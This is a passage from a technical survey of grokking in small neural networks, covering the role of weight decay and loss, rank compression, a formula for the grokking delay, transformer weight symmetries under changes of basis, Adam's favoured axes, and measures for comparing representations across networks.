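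The choice of loss matters too. Mehendale and Chopra trained their MLPs to minimise the squared difference between the outputs and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. All five seeds grokked without weight decay, and raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 moved the average onset of grokking only from step 12,700 to step 13,400. The delay after memorisation is short here because these networks take about 9,100 steps to memorise. The weight norm grew throughout late training, the opposite of what the norm account describes.

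With cross-entropy, the same MLP was highly sensitive to weight decay. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the average onset from step 10,100 to step 2,300, and at 0.3 the weights shrank so far that the network learned nothing. The contrast between the two losses may come partly from the different ranges tested. AdamW shrinks the weights at each step by the product of weight decay and learning rate, and the cross-entropy runs used ten times the learning rate, so the strongest shrinkage in the squared-error runs only equals the weakest in the cross-entropy runs. The squared-error result does show that this MLP can grok with no weight decay.

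Two more studies found generalisation without weight decay. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained an MLP on 80 per cent of the addition table and it reached perfect test accuracy, although there is usually little delay between memorisation and generalisation with a training set that large. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, trained an MLP on 1,000 images of digits with a squared-error loss. Test accuracy became high after about a million steps, long after the network had fitted the training images. When they continued to ten million steps, test accuracy fell substantially while training accuracy stayed near perfect. Weight decay made this late decline smaller.

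Over shorter periods, a network can keep its algorithm without weight decay. Xu removed weight decay from a transformer that had grokked a bracket-counting task, and test accuracy ended at 97.3 per cent, against 98.2 per cent with weight decay left on. Xu concludes that weight decay drives the compression after grokking and not generalisation itself. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the network did not need weight decay to keep the solution, and in Xu's control runs no network found the solution without it.

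The evidence best supports the view that weight decay is one of several factors that can move a network among the solutions that fit its training data. For transformers trained with cross-entropy in the usual way, weight decay seems to determine how quickly the network moves. In other settings, the remaining training loss can move the network instead.

### What the training examples contain

Whatever drives the network towards the algorithm, grokking also depends on which examples are in the training set. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) changed only how they divided the table for addition modulo 97 into training and test sets. A random division puts both members of about half of the mirror-image pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, in the same set. Tian and colleagues kept every pair together, while still using half the table for training.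 The network grokked with the random division but not in any of ten runs with the pairs kept together. As they lowered the proportion of pairs kept together towards 70 per cent, grokking gradually returned.

Tian and colleagues explain the delay using two low-loss regions of weight space, one where the network fits the training examples and one where it fits the held-out examples. When these regions overlap only partly, the network enters the first long before it reaches the overlap. They acknowledge, however, that the optimiser's settings still determine how the network moves within the first region. Theories of weight decay are attempts to explain how long this movement takes.

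The result could also have a simpler cause. A random half of the table includes at least one member of about 75 per cent of the mirror pairs, while the symmetric half covers only 50 per cent. Tian and colleagues suggest something similar, that the symmetric training set carries less information about the task. This can't fully explain the result in every setting, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked after training on a random 30 per cent of the table, which covers only about 51 per cent of the mirror pairs.

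Hwang and Park argue that symmetry causes generalisation. They measured how far a network's predictions differ between inputs that must have the same answer, such as a + b and b + a. Across 20 runs for each task, networks that brought this difference below a certain level went on to reach perfect test accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any network that answers every pair correctly will also treat a + b and b + a alike. The stronger evidence is that encouraging the symmetries during training made networks generalise sooner. Their account helps explain what the network has to learn, but it does less to explain why the network learns it so long after memorisation.

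### Does a fall in rank cause grokking?

Another proposal is that a pressure towards simpler weight matrices drives the transition. Any matrix can be written as a sum of one-directional parts, each with its own strength. Its effective rank measures how many of these parts are substantially strong, so a matrix with ten equally strong parts has an effective rank of 10. Researchers had often seen the effective rank fall at about the time test accuracy rises, but it was unclear which caused which.

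In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the seeds that grokked all memorised their examples almost at once but reached the onset at very different times. The fall in rank moved with the onset, whereas a fall caused by memorising would have come at about the same step in every seed. In the matrix that reads into the MLP, the steepest fall came on average 905 steps after the onset, and the two times had a correlation of 0.99. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, that matrix's effective rank fell by about 60 per cent in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 per cent in seven that memorised but did not grok.

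The timing shows that the fall is part of the transition. It began on average 1,888 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was already around 34 per cent, and was 37 per cent complete by the onset. A different count, which appears again below, decreased fastest before the onset, during the cleanup phase.

To test for cause, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank from the first step. They wrote a matrix as the product of two thinner ones, which caps its rank at their shared inner dimension. This factorisation changes training even without a cap, so they compared each capped network with a full-rank network factored the same way. Each entry in the table covers five seeds, and the average onset includes only the runs that grokked within 25,000 steps.

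| Largest rank allowed | MLP input matrix: runs that grokked | Average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The few low averages come from groups in which some runs never grokked, so they exclude the slowest seeds. These results don't suggest that low rank helps. The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of the rank caps were high enough to allow it, but they still made grokking later or less reliable. In the MLPs without attention, a direct penalty that lowered the rank early also delayed the onset of grokking, from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

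Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their experiments support this for rank, but they do not refute the theories based on norm or efficiency, because a matrix can have a low rank and a large norm, or the reverse. Capping the rank also removes paths that the network might take during training, even when the final solution would satisfy the cap.

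### A formula for the delay

Schiffman derives how long the delay should last from the strength of the weight decay, ω, and the modulus, p. The starting point is the trigonometric solution. At frequency k, the right answer gets a score of 1 and the answer next to it gets cos(2πk/p), so each unit of that wave adds ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/p) to the right answer's lead over its neighbour. If the wave has strength αₖ, the total lead is

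m = Σ αₖψₖ,

summed over the (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The network has memorised its examples, but its waves are still negligible, so m starts near zero. Grokking happens when m reaches some level δ.

After memorisation, weight decay and the training loss both change the lead m. Weight decay shrinks every wave at the rate ω, which changes the lead at the rate −ωm. The training loss pushes the lead back up. Schiffman assumes that this push makes the smallest change in the strengths that increases the lead by a given amount. That change is proportional to ψ, so a push of size γ adds γ Σψₖ² to the lead per unit of time.

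For odd p, that sum is exactly 3p/4. With p = 7, the three values of ψ are 0.377, 1.223 and 1.901, and their squares add up to 5.25. A larger modulus has more frequencies, which makes the sum larger and lets the lead grow faster.

Schiffman also assumes that the push is proportional to the weight decay it corrects, so γ = cω for some constant c. Together these give

dm/dt = −ωm + cω(3p/4).

Starting from zero, the solution is m(t) = κp(1 − e^(−ωt)), where κ = 3c/4. Setting m equal to δ and writing p_crit for δ/κ gives the delay

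τ = −(1/ω) ln(1 − p_crit/p).

When p is much larger than p_crit, the logarithm is close to −p_crit/p, so the delay is approximately p_crit/(ωp), which is the 1/(ωp) law. When p is below p_crit, the lead levels off before it reaches δ and the network never groks. For real training runs, a fitted constant Ω replaces 1/ω to account for the learning rate and the optimiser.

Schiffman tested this on transformers with one and two layers, using half the table for training and 12 seeds for each setting. With p fixed at 53 and ω between 0.3 and 3, the delay scaled as ω to the power −0.95 in the two-layer networks and −1.02 in the one-layer networks, where the formula predicts −1. With ω fixed at 1 and p between 31 and 101, the full formula accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation for two layers, with Ω about 3,800 and p_crit about 21. For one layer it accounted for 99.8 per cent, with Ω at 2,767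 and p_crit at 23.1. Two-layer networks with p = 11, 13 and 17, all below the fitted p_crit, failed to grok in 50,000 steps. The simple 1/p form is only a rough approximation at these sizes, since at p = 31 the full formula gives a delay about 1.7 times as long.

A larger modulus also means more training examples, which alone might shorten the delay. Schiffman checked this by keeping p = 31 and adding examples in two ways. One network learned several separate copies of the task, and another learned a version in which each number had two or three interchangeable names. The delays differed from the formula's value for p = 31 by no more than about a third, while a rule based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.

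That control changed the number of examples but always trained on half of each table. Kataria varied the share of the table in a sweep of 384 settings for two-hidden-layer MLPs, and found that the onset of generalisation scaled as the training share to the power −2.04, so doubling the share cut the number of steps before onset to about a quarter. The exponent for weight decay was −0.64, clearly weaker than Schiffman's. The difference may come from what each sweep measured. Kataria fitted the step at which the network generalises, which includes the time spent memorising, and pooled settings that trained on as much as 97 per cent of the table. The formula describes only the wait after memorisation, so it does not apply when the network memorises and generalises at the same time.

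For transformers, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.757 for the time to grok above a threshold weight decay of about 0.016. Kataria puts the threshold near 1.0, although more than half the networks at some of the lower settings still grokked. These thresholds depend partly on how long the researchers train the networks. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grok at about step 11,900 with a weight decay of 1. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, they would need about 40,000 steps at 0.3 and 120,000 at 0.1, but the runs at those settings ended at step 25,000. Six of the seven networks counted as never grokking may therefore have needed more training.

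The law is less accurate at predicting the absolute delay in a new setting. Schiffman's constants for one layer give about 750 steps at p = 97. Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers had the same width, learning rate and weight decay, but their delay averaged about 11,700 steps. Their training set was 30 per cent of the table instead of half. By Kataria's exponent, that difference would lengthen the delay by a factor of almost three, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. The law also gives a single delay for each ω and p, but the delays in those transformers differed by more than a factor of three across seeds. It describes well how the average delay changes with ω and p in a fixed set-up, but its good fits do not establish the assumption that the training loss pushes along ψ.

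### Do the solutions spread out or narrow afterwards?

Schiffman's reasoning also implies that weight decay should spread the solution over more frequencies once a network has grokked. This assumes that the squared weight norm is about equal to the sum of the squared strengths, Σαₖ². The norm needed to keep a lead of δ is then smallest when the network uses every frequency, with each αₖ proportional to ψₖ. For p = 53, the best single frequency needs a squared norm of about δ²/4, while all 26 together need about δ²/40.

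Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, and they grokked it at about epoch 800, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. At epoch 900, Schiffman made two copies of each model and trained both to epoch 20,000, one with weight decay and one without. With weight decay, the algorithmic core, the part of the activations that is both necessary and sufficient for the task, grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Without weight decay, the core stayed compact.

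Mehendale and Chopra seem to have found the reverse. They deleted the weakest directions of a weight matrix and counted how many they had to keep so that the network's outputs changed by no more than 10 per cent. Three thousand steps before the onset, they had to keep 27 to 53 directions, depending on the matrix. By the end of training they needed only 8 to 13, and about four frequencies held 90 per cent of the strength in the embedding.

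| | Schiffman | Mehendale and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | two layers | one layer |
| Modulus p | 53 | 97 |
| Share of table in training | 50% | 30% |
| Dropout | 10% | none listed |
| Length of training | 20,000 epochs, 25 times the grokking epoch | 25,000 steps, about twice the average onset |
| What is counted | dimensions of the activations | directions of each weight matrix |
| Test applied | keeping them preserves accuracy, and removing them reduces it to chance | keeping them preserves the outputs to within 10% |

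Some of the disagreement comes from what was counted. In Schiffman's networks, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance grew, because a network with many redundant waves can lose most of them and still answer correctly. Mehendale and Chopra did not measure this second number for their transformers.

But the counts can't explain everything. If 26 waves are equally strong, deleting one changes the outputs by about 20 per cent, twice what Mehendale and Chopra allow. Their method would have to keep all 26, which takes 52 directions. So a network with as many active frequencies as Schiffman's final network would probably look wide on either measure.

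The length of training is a more promising explanation. At epoch 2,000, two and a half times as long as they took to grok, Schiffman's networks needed 10 dimensions to preserve accuracy, and removing 18 reduced it to chance. Mehendale and Chopra stopped training at about the same stage, and their numbers are similar. Most of the growth in Schiffman's numbers came after epoch 2,000.

Dropout may also matter. Both of Schiffman's branches used it, so the comparison shows that weight decay is needed for the growth when dropout is present, but not that weight decay would be enough without dropout. Because dropout switches off neurons at random during training, it favours networks that keep spare copies of their computation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout did not concentrate on a few frequencies.

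The argument for spreading also has a weak point, because a wave's strength in the scores is the product of weights from several matrices. If three matrices contribute equally, the smallest squared norm that can produce a strength α grows as α to the power 2/3. One strong wave then needs a smaller squared norm than several weak ones with the same total strength, so weight decay could favour a few frequencies, as long as they keep every wrong answer well below the right one. Whether weight decay favours a few frequencies or many depends on how the architecture builds its waves, and Schiffman's derivation assumes one of the two.

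Neither study varied training length and dropout together. A further experiment could train Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers for about 300,000 steps, 25 times their average onset, with and without dropout, and using both counts. This would show whether the transformers' narrow solutions are final or only an early stage.

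## Which changes of basis leave a transformer's behaviour exactly the same?

Counts of directions and frequencies describe what a network has learned only if they do not depend on the coordinates used to store its weights. To find which quantities meet that condition, we need a list of the transformer's weight symmetries, which are the changes to its weights that leave its output the same for every input. Several papers call these gauge symmetries, after the physics term for a redundancy in a description, and van Nierop (2024) works out the parallel in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*.

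### Following one change of basis through the network

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition has no normalisation layer, which makes it the easiest case. Its matrices fall into two groups. The token and position embeddings, the heads' output matrices and the MLP's second matrix write to the residual stream. The MLP's first matrix and the unembedding read from it, as do three matrices in each attention head, which produce the query, the key and the value. (The dot product of a query from one position and a key from another determines how much the head copies between them, and the value is what it copies.)

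Take any invertible matrix M with 128 rows and 128 columns. Treating vectors as rows, multiply every writing matrix by M on the right and every reading matrix by M⁻¹ on the left. Now follow an input through the network:

1. Where the embedding used to put the vector x into the stream, it now puts xM.
2. A head that reads with the matrix W gets (xM)(M⁻¹W) = xW, exactly as before. Its queries, keys, values and attention weights are all unchanged.
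3. Where the head used to write z, it now writes zM. The stream becomes xM + zM = (x + z)M.
4. The MLP also reads what it read before, so its neurons have the same activations, and its output arrives multiplied by M.
5. The unembedding's M⁻¹ cancels the M in the stream, and every answer gets its old score.

M must be the same everywhere because the third step adds vectors from different layers, and the sum is meaningful only if they all use the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026) makes this point about rotations in language models, where one rotation has to act on the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix together. Nothing else in the derivation restricts M, because the network only adds to the stream or multiplies it by a matrix.

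Suppose one entry of such a product comes from the activation (3, 1) and the reading vector (2, 1), so it equals 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A rotation of 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so the two vectors become (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still 1 + 6 = 7. If M doubles the first coordinate instead, the activation becomes (6, 1) and the reading vector needs the inverse change, becoming (1, 1), which again gives 7. Doubling the first coordinate of both would give 25. Rotations are the special case in which both vectors undergo the same change, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

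At width 128, M has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries that can vary independently. For M to be a rotation, each of its 128 rows must have length 1, and each of the 8,128 pairs of rows must be perpendicular. That leaves 16,384 − 128 − 8,128 = 8,128 dimensions of rotations. The other 8,256 dimensions are stretches, since any invertible M is a stretch along perpendicular directions followed by a rotation.

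### What normalisation rules out

Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. A change of basis that doubles the first coordinate makes (3, 1) about 1.92 times as long but (1, 3) only 1.14 times as long. RMSNorm would then divide the two vectors by different factors, and no fixed reading matrix can compensate for a factor that varies between activations. M must therefore change all lengths by the same factor, which makes it a rotation apart from an overall scale that the normalisation removes.

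RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Rotating the stream mixes the coordinates, so the gains would act on the wrong quantities. Multiplying the gains into the matrices applied next, and then setting every gain to 1, avoids this problem without changing the output. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that every rotation is a symmetry after this change.

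If the normalisation gains are not folded into the adjacent weights, far fewer changes of basis preserve the model's behaviour. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that the only remaining rotations reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, as long as no two coordinates have the same gains at every normalisation. Five public language models contained no such pair. In a numerical check on seven models, random changes of the permitted kind altered the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose normalisation does not permit it, altered them by about 106. This restriction matters for keeping a model in its original format, but it does not limit the function the model computes, since folding the gains removes it.

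GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. The subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). With the gains folded in, a rotation still preserves the model's behaviour if it keeps that direction fixed. At width 128, this condition reduces the dimension of the set of allowed rotations from 8,128 to 8,001. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the condition by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. LayerNorm then becomes RMSNorm, and any rotation works again.

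### Choosing a rotation to shrink a model

Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to use the symmetry to make language models smaller. They first considered comparing their method to deleting the rows or columns with the smallest weights. But deleting just a few columns raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, from a normal value of around 10 into the thousands. Information is too spread out across the stored coordinates for columns to be deleted this way without damaging the model's predictions.

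SliceGPT runs sample text through the model, finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and rotates the residual stream so that these become the first coordinates. Because these directions differ between layers, each layer gets its own rotation, and a small extra matrix on the residual connection translates from one layer's coordinates to the next. Up to this point, the model computes exactly the same function. SliceGPT then deletes the last coordinates, which vary least, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

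With a quarter of the directions deleted, Llama 2 70B kept 96 per cent of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks, or 99 per cent after a short round of further training. Generating text took 66 per cent of the original computation on A100 processors. Without the further training, perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60, so the deletion makes the model's predictions worse, which the rotation alone does not.

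### Inside attention heads

Each attention head also allows changes of basis that do not involve the residual stream. A head's score for two positions with vectors x and y is the dot product of xW_Q and yW_K, or xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ, so it depends on the two matrices only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. If we multiply W_Q on the right by any invertible matrix A and W_K on the right by the transpose of A⁻¹, A cancels in this product. Similarly, we can multiply W_V on the right by an invertible matrix B and W_O on the left by B⁻¹. B cancels because the head averages the value vectors over positions with the same weights for every coordinate. Reordering the heads also leaves the output unchanged, since the network adds their outputs.

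*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that these are the only symmetries of an attention layer, provided that all its matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost all possible weights meet both conditions. Grokked networks may come close to violating the full-rank condition, because their matrices end up with a low effective rank. If a head hardly uses some direction of its queries, the matching part of the key matrix can change with almost no effect. The theorem also covers only one layer. Whether deep networks with ordinary attention have other symmetries remains open, according to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), so the changes derived here are certain to preserve the output but may not be the only ones that do.

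Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which reduces the freedom in each attention head. It rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the matrix A must commute with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only a rotation and a scaling for each pair of coordinates that rotate together. A head of width 32 would have 32 dimensions of query-key freedom instead of 1,024. The freedom between values and outputs stays the same.

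### Why neurons are different

In the MLP, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which rules out rotations. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (3, −1). ReLU turns these into (3, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

Suppose a matrix A acts on the inputs z before ReLU, and some fixed matrix can undo its effect afterwards. Each new neuron then computes max(0, a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …), whose graph bends where the sum crosses zero. This must equal a weighted sum of the old neurons' outputs max(0, zᵢ), which bends only where a single zᵢ crosses zero. The bends can coincide only if the new neuron's sum contains just one zᵢ, and its coefficient must be positive because the old neuron's output is zero whenever zᵢ is negative. So each new neuron is a positive multiple of one old neuron, and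 the only available changes are to reorder the neurons and to multiply each one by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

The argument assumes the inputs can take any values. In an actual network, slightly changing the incoming weights of a neuron that is off for every input has no effect. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways such extra symmetries arise, and proves that for suitable architectures a substantial set of weight settings has none.

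The neurons have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats their axes differently from rotations of those axes. Nanda and colleagues could therefore sensibly ask how many of the 512 neurons follow a single frequency, a question that would mean little for the coordinates of the residual stream.

The table counts the continuous symmetries of their network. The last column counts those that also leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

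| Part of the network | Permitted changes | Dimensions | Dimensions that keep the squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, width 128 | any invertible map | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| Queries and keys, four heads of width 32 | any invertible map per head | 4,096 | 1,984 |
| Values and outputs, four heads of width 32 | any invertible map per head | 4,096 | 1,984 |
| 512 ReLU neurons | positive scaling of each neuron | 512 | 0 |

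The third column adds up to 25,088. A network of this shape has about 227,000 weights, so roughly a ninth of the directions in which the weights can change do not affect its behaviour.

### What weight decay can distinguish

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation does not change. For the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 1), the squares add up to 15 both before and after the quarter turn. For the stretched pair, (6, 1) and (1, 1), they add up to 39. All three pairs have the dot product 7, but weight decay penalises the stretched pair more.

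The same arithmetic applies to the pentagon from the opening example, whose stretched version gave exactly the same scores. Suppose the corners and arrows all have length 1 in the regular pentagon, and the weights store their coordinates directly. The squared weights then add up to 10 for the regular pentagon and about 15.6 for the stretched one, so weight decay would pull the stretched pentagon back towards the regular one during training.

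In a full network, let w² be the sum of the squared weights that write along a given direction of the residual stream, and r² the sum of those that read from it. Stretching the stream by a factor s in that direction changes their total to s²w² + r²/s². This is smallest when s⁴ = r²/w², so the total is already at its minimum only if w² = r². If a network uses every direction of its stream, two versions of it that meet this condition in every direction can differ only by a rotation. Weight decay therefore fixes the 8,256 dimensions of stretches but not the 8,128 dimensions of rotations.

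*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) states the corresponding result for networks without nonlinearities. Any invertible change of basis between layers leaves the loss unchanged, but when the loss includes a penalty on squared weights, only rotations leave it unchanged. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) likewise finds that, in small networks, the penalty removes the freedom to rescale weights and favours balanced weights.

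This result, like the symmetry itself, applies only to versions of a single network, and the balance is exact only when the weight penalty is part of the loss. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so networks trained with it may be only roughly balanced.

### How Adam can favour some axes

The loss and weight decay do not depend on how the residual stream is oriented, so plain gradient descent has no preferred axis. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way. A rotated copy of the starting network therefore trains into a rotated copy of the final one.

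Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, instead keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is +1 or −1 for every weight, whatever its gradient's size. A gradient of (3, 1) therefore gives a step along (1, 1), ignoring the overall sign and size. If we first turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Turned back into the original coordinates, this step is about (1.41, 0), a different direction from before. A turn of 90 degrees doesn't cause this change, because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that reorderings and sign flips of the axes are the only rotations after which Adam, in general, still takes the same step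 once it is turned back.

Singh tested this on pairs of two-layer transformers for addition modulo 47. The networks in each pair were identical except that one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of every head. Both computed the same function at the start and then saw the same data in the same order. With Adam, their scores separated at the first step by about 10,000 times as much as when Singh only added tiny random errors to the weights. The initial rotation did not change the product of the query and key matrices, but by the end of training this product differed by 56 per cent between the two networks. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one step size for all weights, the networks separated no more than the random errors would cause.

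Two runs of Adam can start as rotated copies of each other and end as networks that differ by more than a change of coordinates. Singh repeated the experiment on text and used Procrustes alignment to rotate one trained network onto the other. Averaging the weights of the aligned pair raised the loss by 0.052 for Adam and by almost nothing for the rotation-equivariant methods.

Researchers first noticed the residual stream's favoured axes through odd measurements in language models. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million weights and a stream of width 1,280, and found that in a typical layer between 20 and 60 of the coordinates sometimes reached values far beyond the usual range. If features pointed in random directions, they would spread over all the coordinates, and the values within one activation would roughly follow a bell curve. The team measured the departure from a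 bell curve using kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues found that replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. One used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and both had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream itself. In the first model, the extreme values reappeared when the team viewed the activations in the layers' shared coordinates. In the second, whose layers shared no coordinates, only slight traces remained. The effect seems to come from many layers storing their weights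 in the same coordinates. The team suspected that the Adam optimizer was responsible but said they had not proved it.

In a follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model with 12 million weights on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, until both had the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so its low value is not due to shorter training. This is good evidence that Adam causes the effect in that model, although Caples and Neuhaus do not explain how Adam's rescaling makes features line up with the axes.

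Other experiments show that Adam also benefits from the weights' original axes. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights trained much worse when a rotation mixed all its weights. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues lost no performance, but their rotations changed only the coordinates of the residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that the harm grows as a rotation mixes more of the weights, and that rotating only within each neuron's incoming weights, which resembles a rotation of the stream, preserves performance.

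Rotating a finished network leaves its output the same even if training favours certain axes. The favoured axes affect which of the equivalent networks training is likely to produce. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, gradient descent is as likely to reach one rotated copy of a solution as any other. With Adam, copies are guaranteed to be equally likely only if they differ by reordered axes and flipped signs. Most grokked networks in the literature were trained with AdamW, so networks trained from separate seeds may share a tendency to align features with the axes, though no particular coordinate is special in advance.

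### What a rotation leaves intact

An analyst can avoid dependence on the choice of basis by measuring only quantities that the symmetries preserve. For an attention head, these are the query-key product W_QW_Kᵀ and the output-value product W_VW_O, which stay the same under any change of basis inside the head. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that in practice these products characterise the attention layer completely. Rotating the residual stream rotates both products, but the attention score between any two tokens remains the same.

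The next table compares rotations of the residual stream with stretches, which also preserve behaviour in a network without normalisation. The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of its rank-one parts, and researchers use them to calculate its effective rank.

| Quantity | After a rotation | After a stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, neuron activations and output scores | same | same |
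| Products that run from one token to another, or from neurons to output scores | same | same |
| Inner products, lengths and angles of the embedding vectors | same | different |
| Singular values of each weight matrix | same | different |
| Strength of each frequency in the embedding | same | different, but an absent frequency stays absent |

The last row explains why it was possible to read the Fourier algorithm without first choosing coordinates for the stream. Let E_a be the embedding vector of the number a. To find out how strongly the embedding contains frequency k, Nanda and colleagues in effect calculate two weighted sums of these vectors,

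C = Σ cos(2πka/p) E_a and S = Σ sin(2πka/p) E_a,

where each sum runs over all the numbers a from 0 to p − 1. The weights in these sums depend only on the input numbers. If a rotation turns every E_a, it turns C and S in the same way, and their lengths do not change. The power at frequency k is the sum of the two squared lengths. Multiplying it out gives

|C|² + |S|² = Σ cos(2πk(a − b)/p) E_a · E_b,

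now summed over all pairs of numbers a and b. The coordinates of the stream have disappeared, and only inner products between embedding vectors remain.

For the regular pentagon with corners at distance 1 from the origin, the power is 12.5 at frequency 1 and 0 at frequency 2 under any rotation. Doubling the horizontal coordinates raises the power at frequency 1 to 31.25 but leaves frequency 2 at 0, because C and S are both zero there and every matrix maps the zero vector to zero. An invertible change of basis therefore never changes which frequencies are present in an embedding, and a rotation also preserves their relative strengths.

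Researchers can use this spectrum to compare runs. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026), for instance, summarises a network's circuit by the share of power at each frequency. But networks with the same spectrum are not necessarily rotated copies of each other, because the spectrum does not record the angles between the circles for different frequencies. The circles may lie in perpendicular planes in one network but not in another. The full table of inner products records these angles, and if two embeddings of the same width have identical tables, some rotation carries one onto the other.

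## Are separately trained grokked networks rotated copies of one another?

Two training runs will never produce activations with exactly the same inner products, so the practical question is how closely a rotation can align one network's activations with another's. The answer depends on the architecture. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, one seed's output layer works on another seed's hidden activations after a fitted rotation, although the two hidden layers are far from being rotated copies. Transformers that add using only a few frequencies usually learn different frequencies in different seeds, and then no rotation can align their activations.

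### Three ways to compare activations

Suppose we feed the same inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer from each as matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. We then subtract each column's average from its entries. The three standard measures compare the columns of X with those of Y.

**Procrustes alignment** finds the rotation R that makes ‖X − YR‖² as small as possible, where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying out gives

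‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀYᵀX),

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. As *Geometric Stability* (2026) explains, the best R comes from the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. The solution is R = UVᵀ, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values. Dividing that sum by ‖X‖‖Y‖ gives a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that a rotation and a change of overall size turn one set of activations into the other. Some papers report a distance instead. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), for example, it runs from 0 to 2 for matrices scaled to the same size.

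**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If Q_X and Q_Y are matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the column spaces of X and Y, the correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. Their average is a common summary score.

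**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares XXᵀ with YYᵀ, the two networks' tables of inner products between inputs. CKA equals 1 only when the tables are the same up to a constant factor. For two layers of the same width, this is also the condition for one to be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

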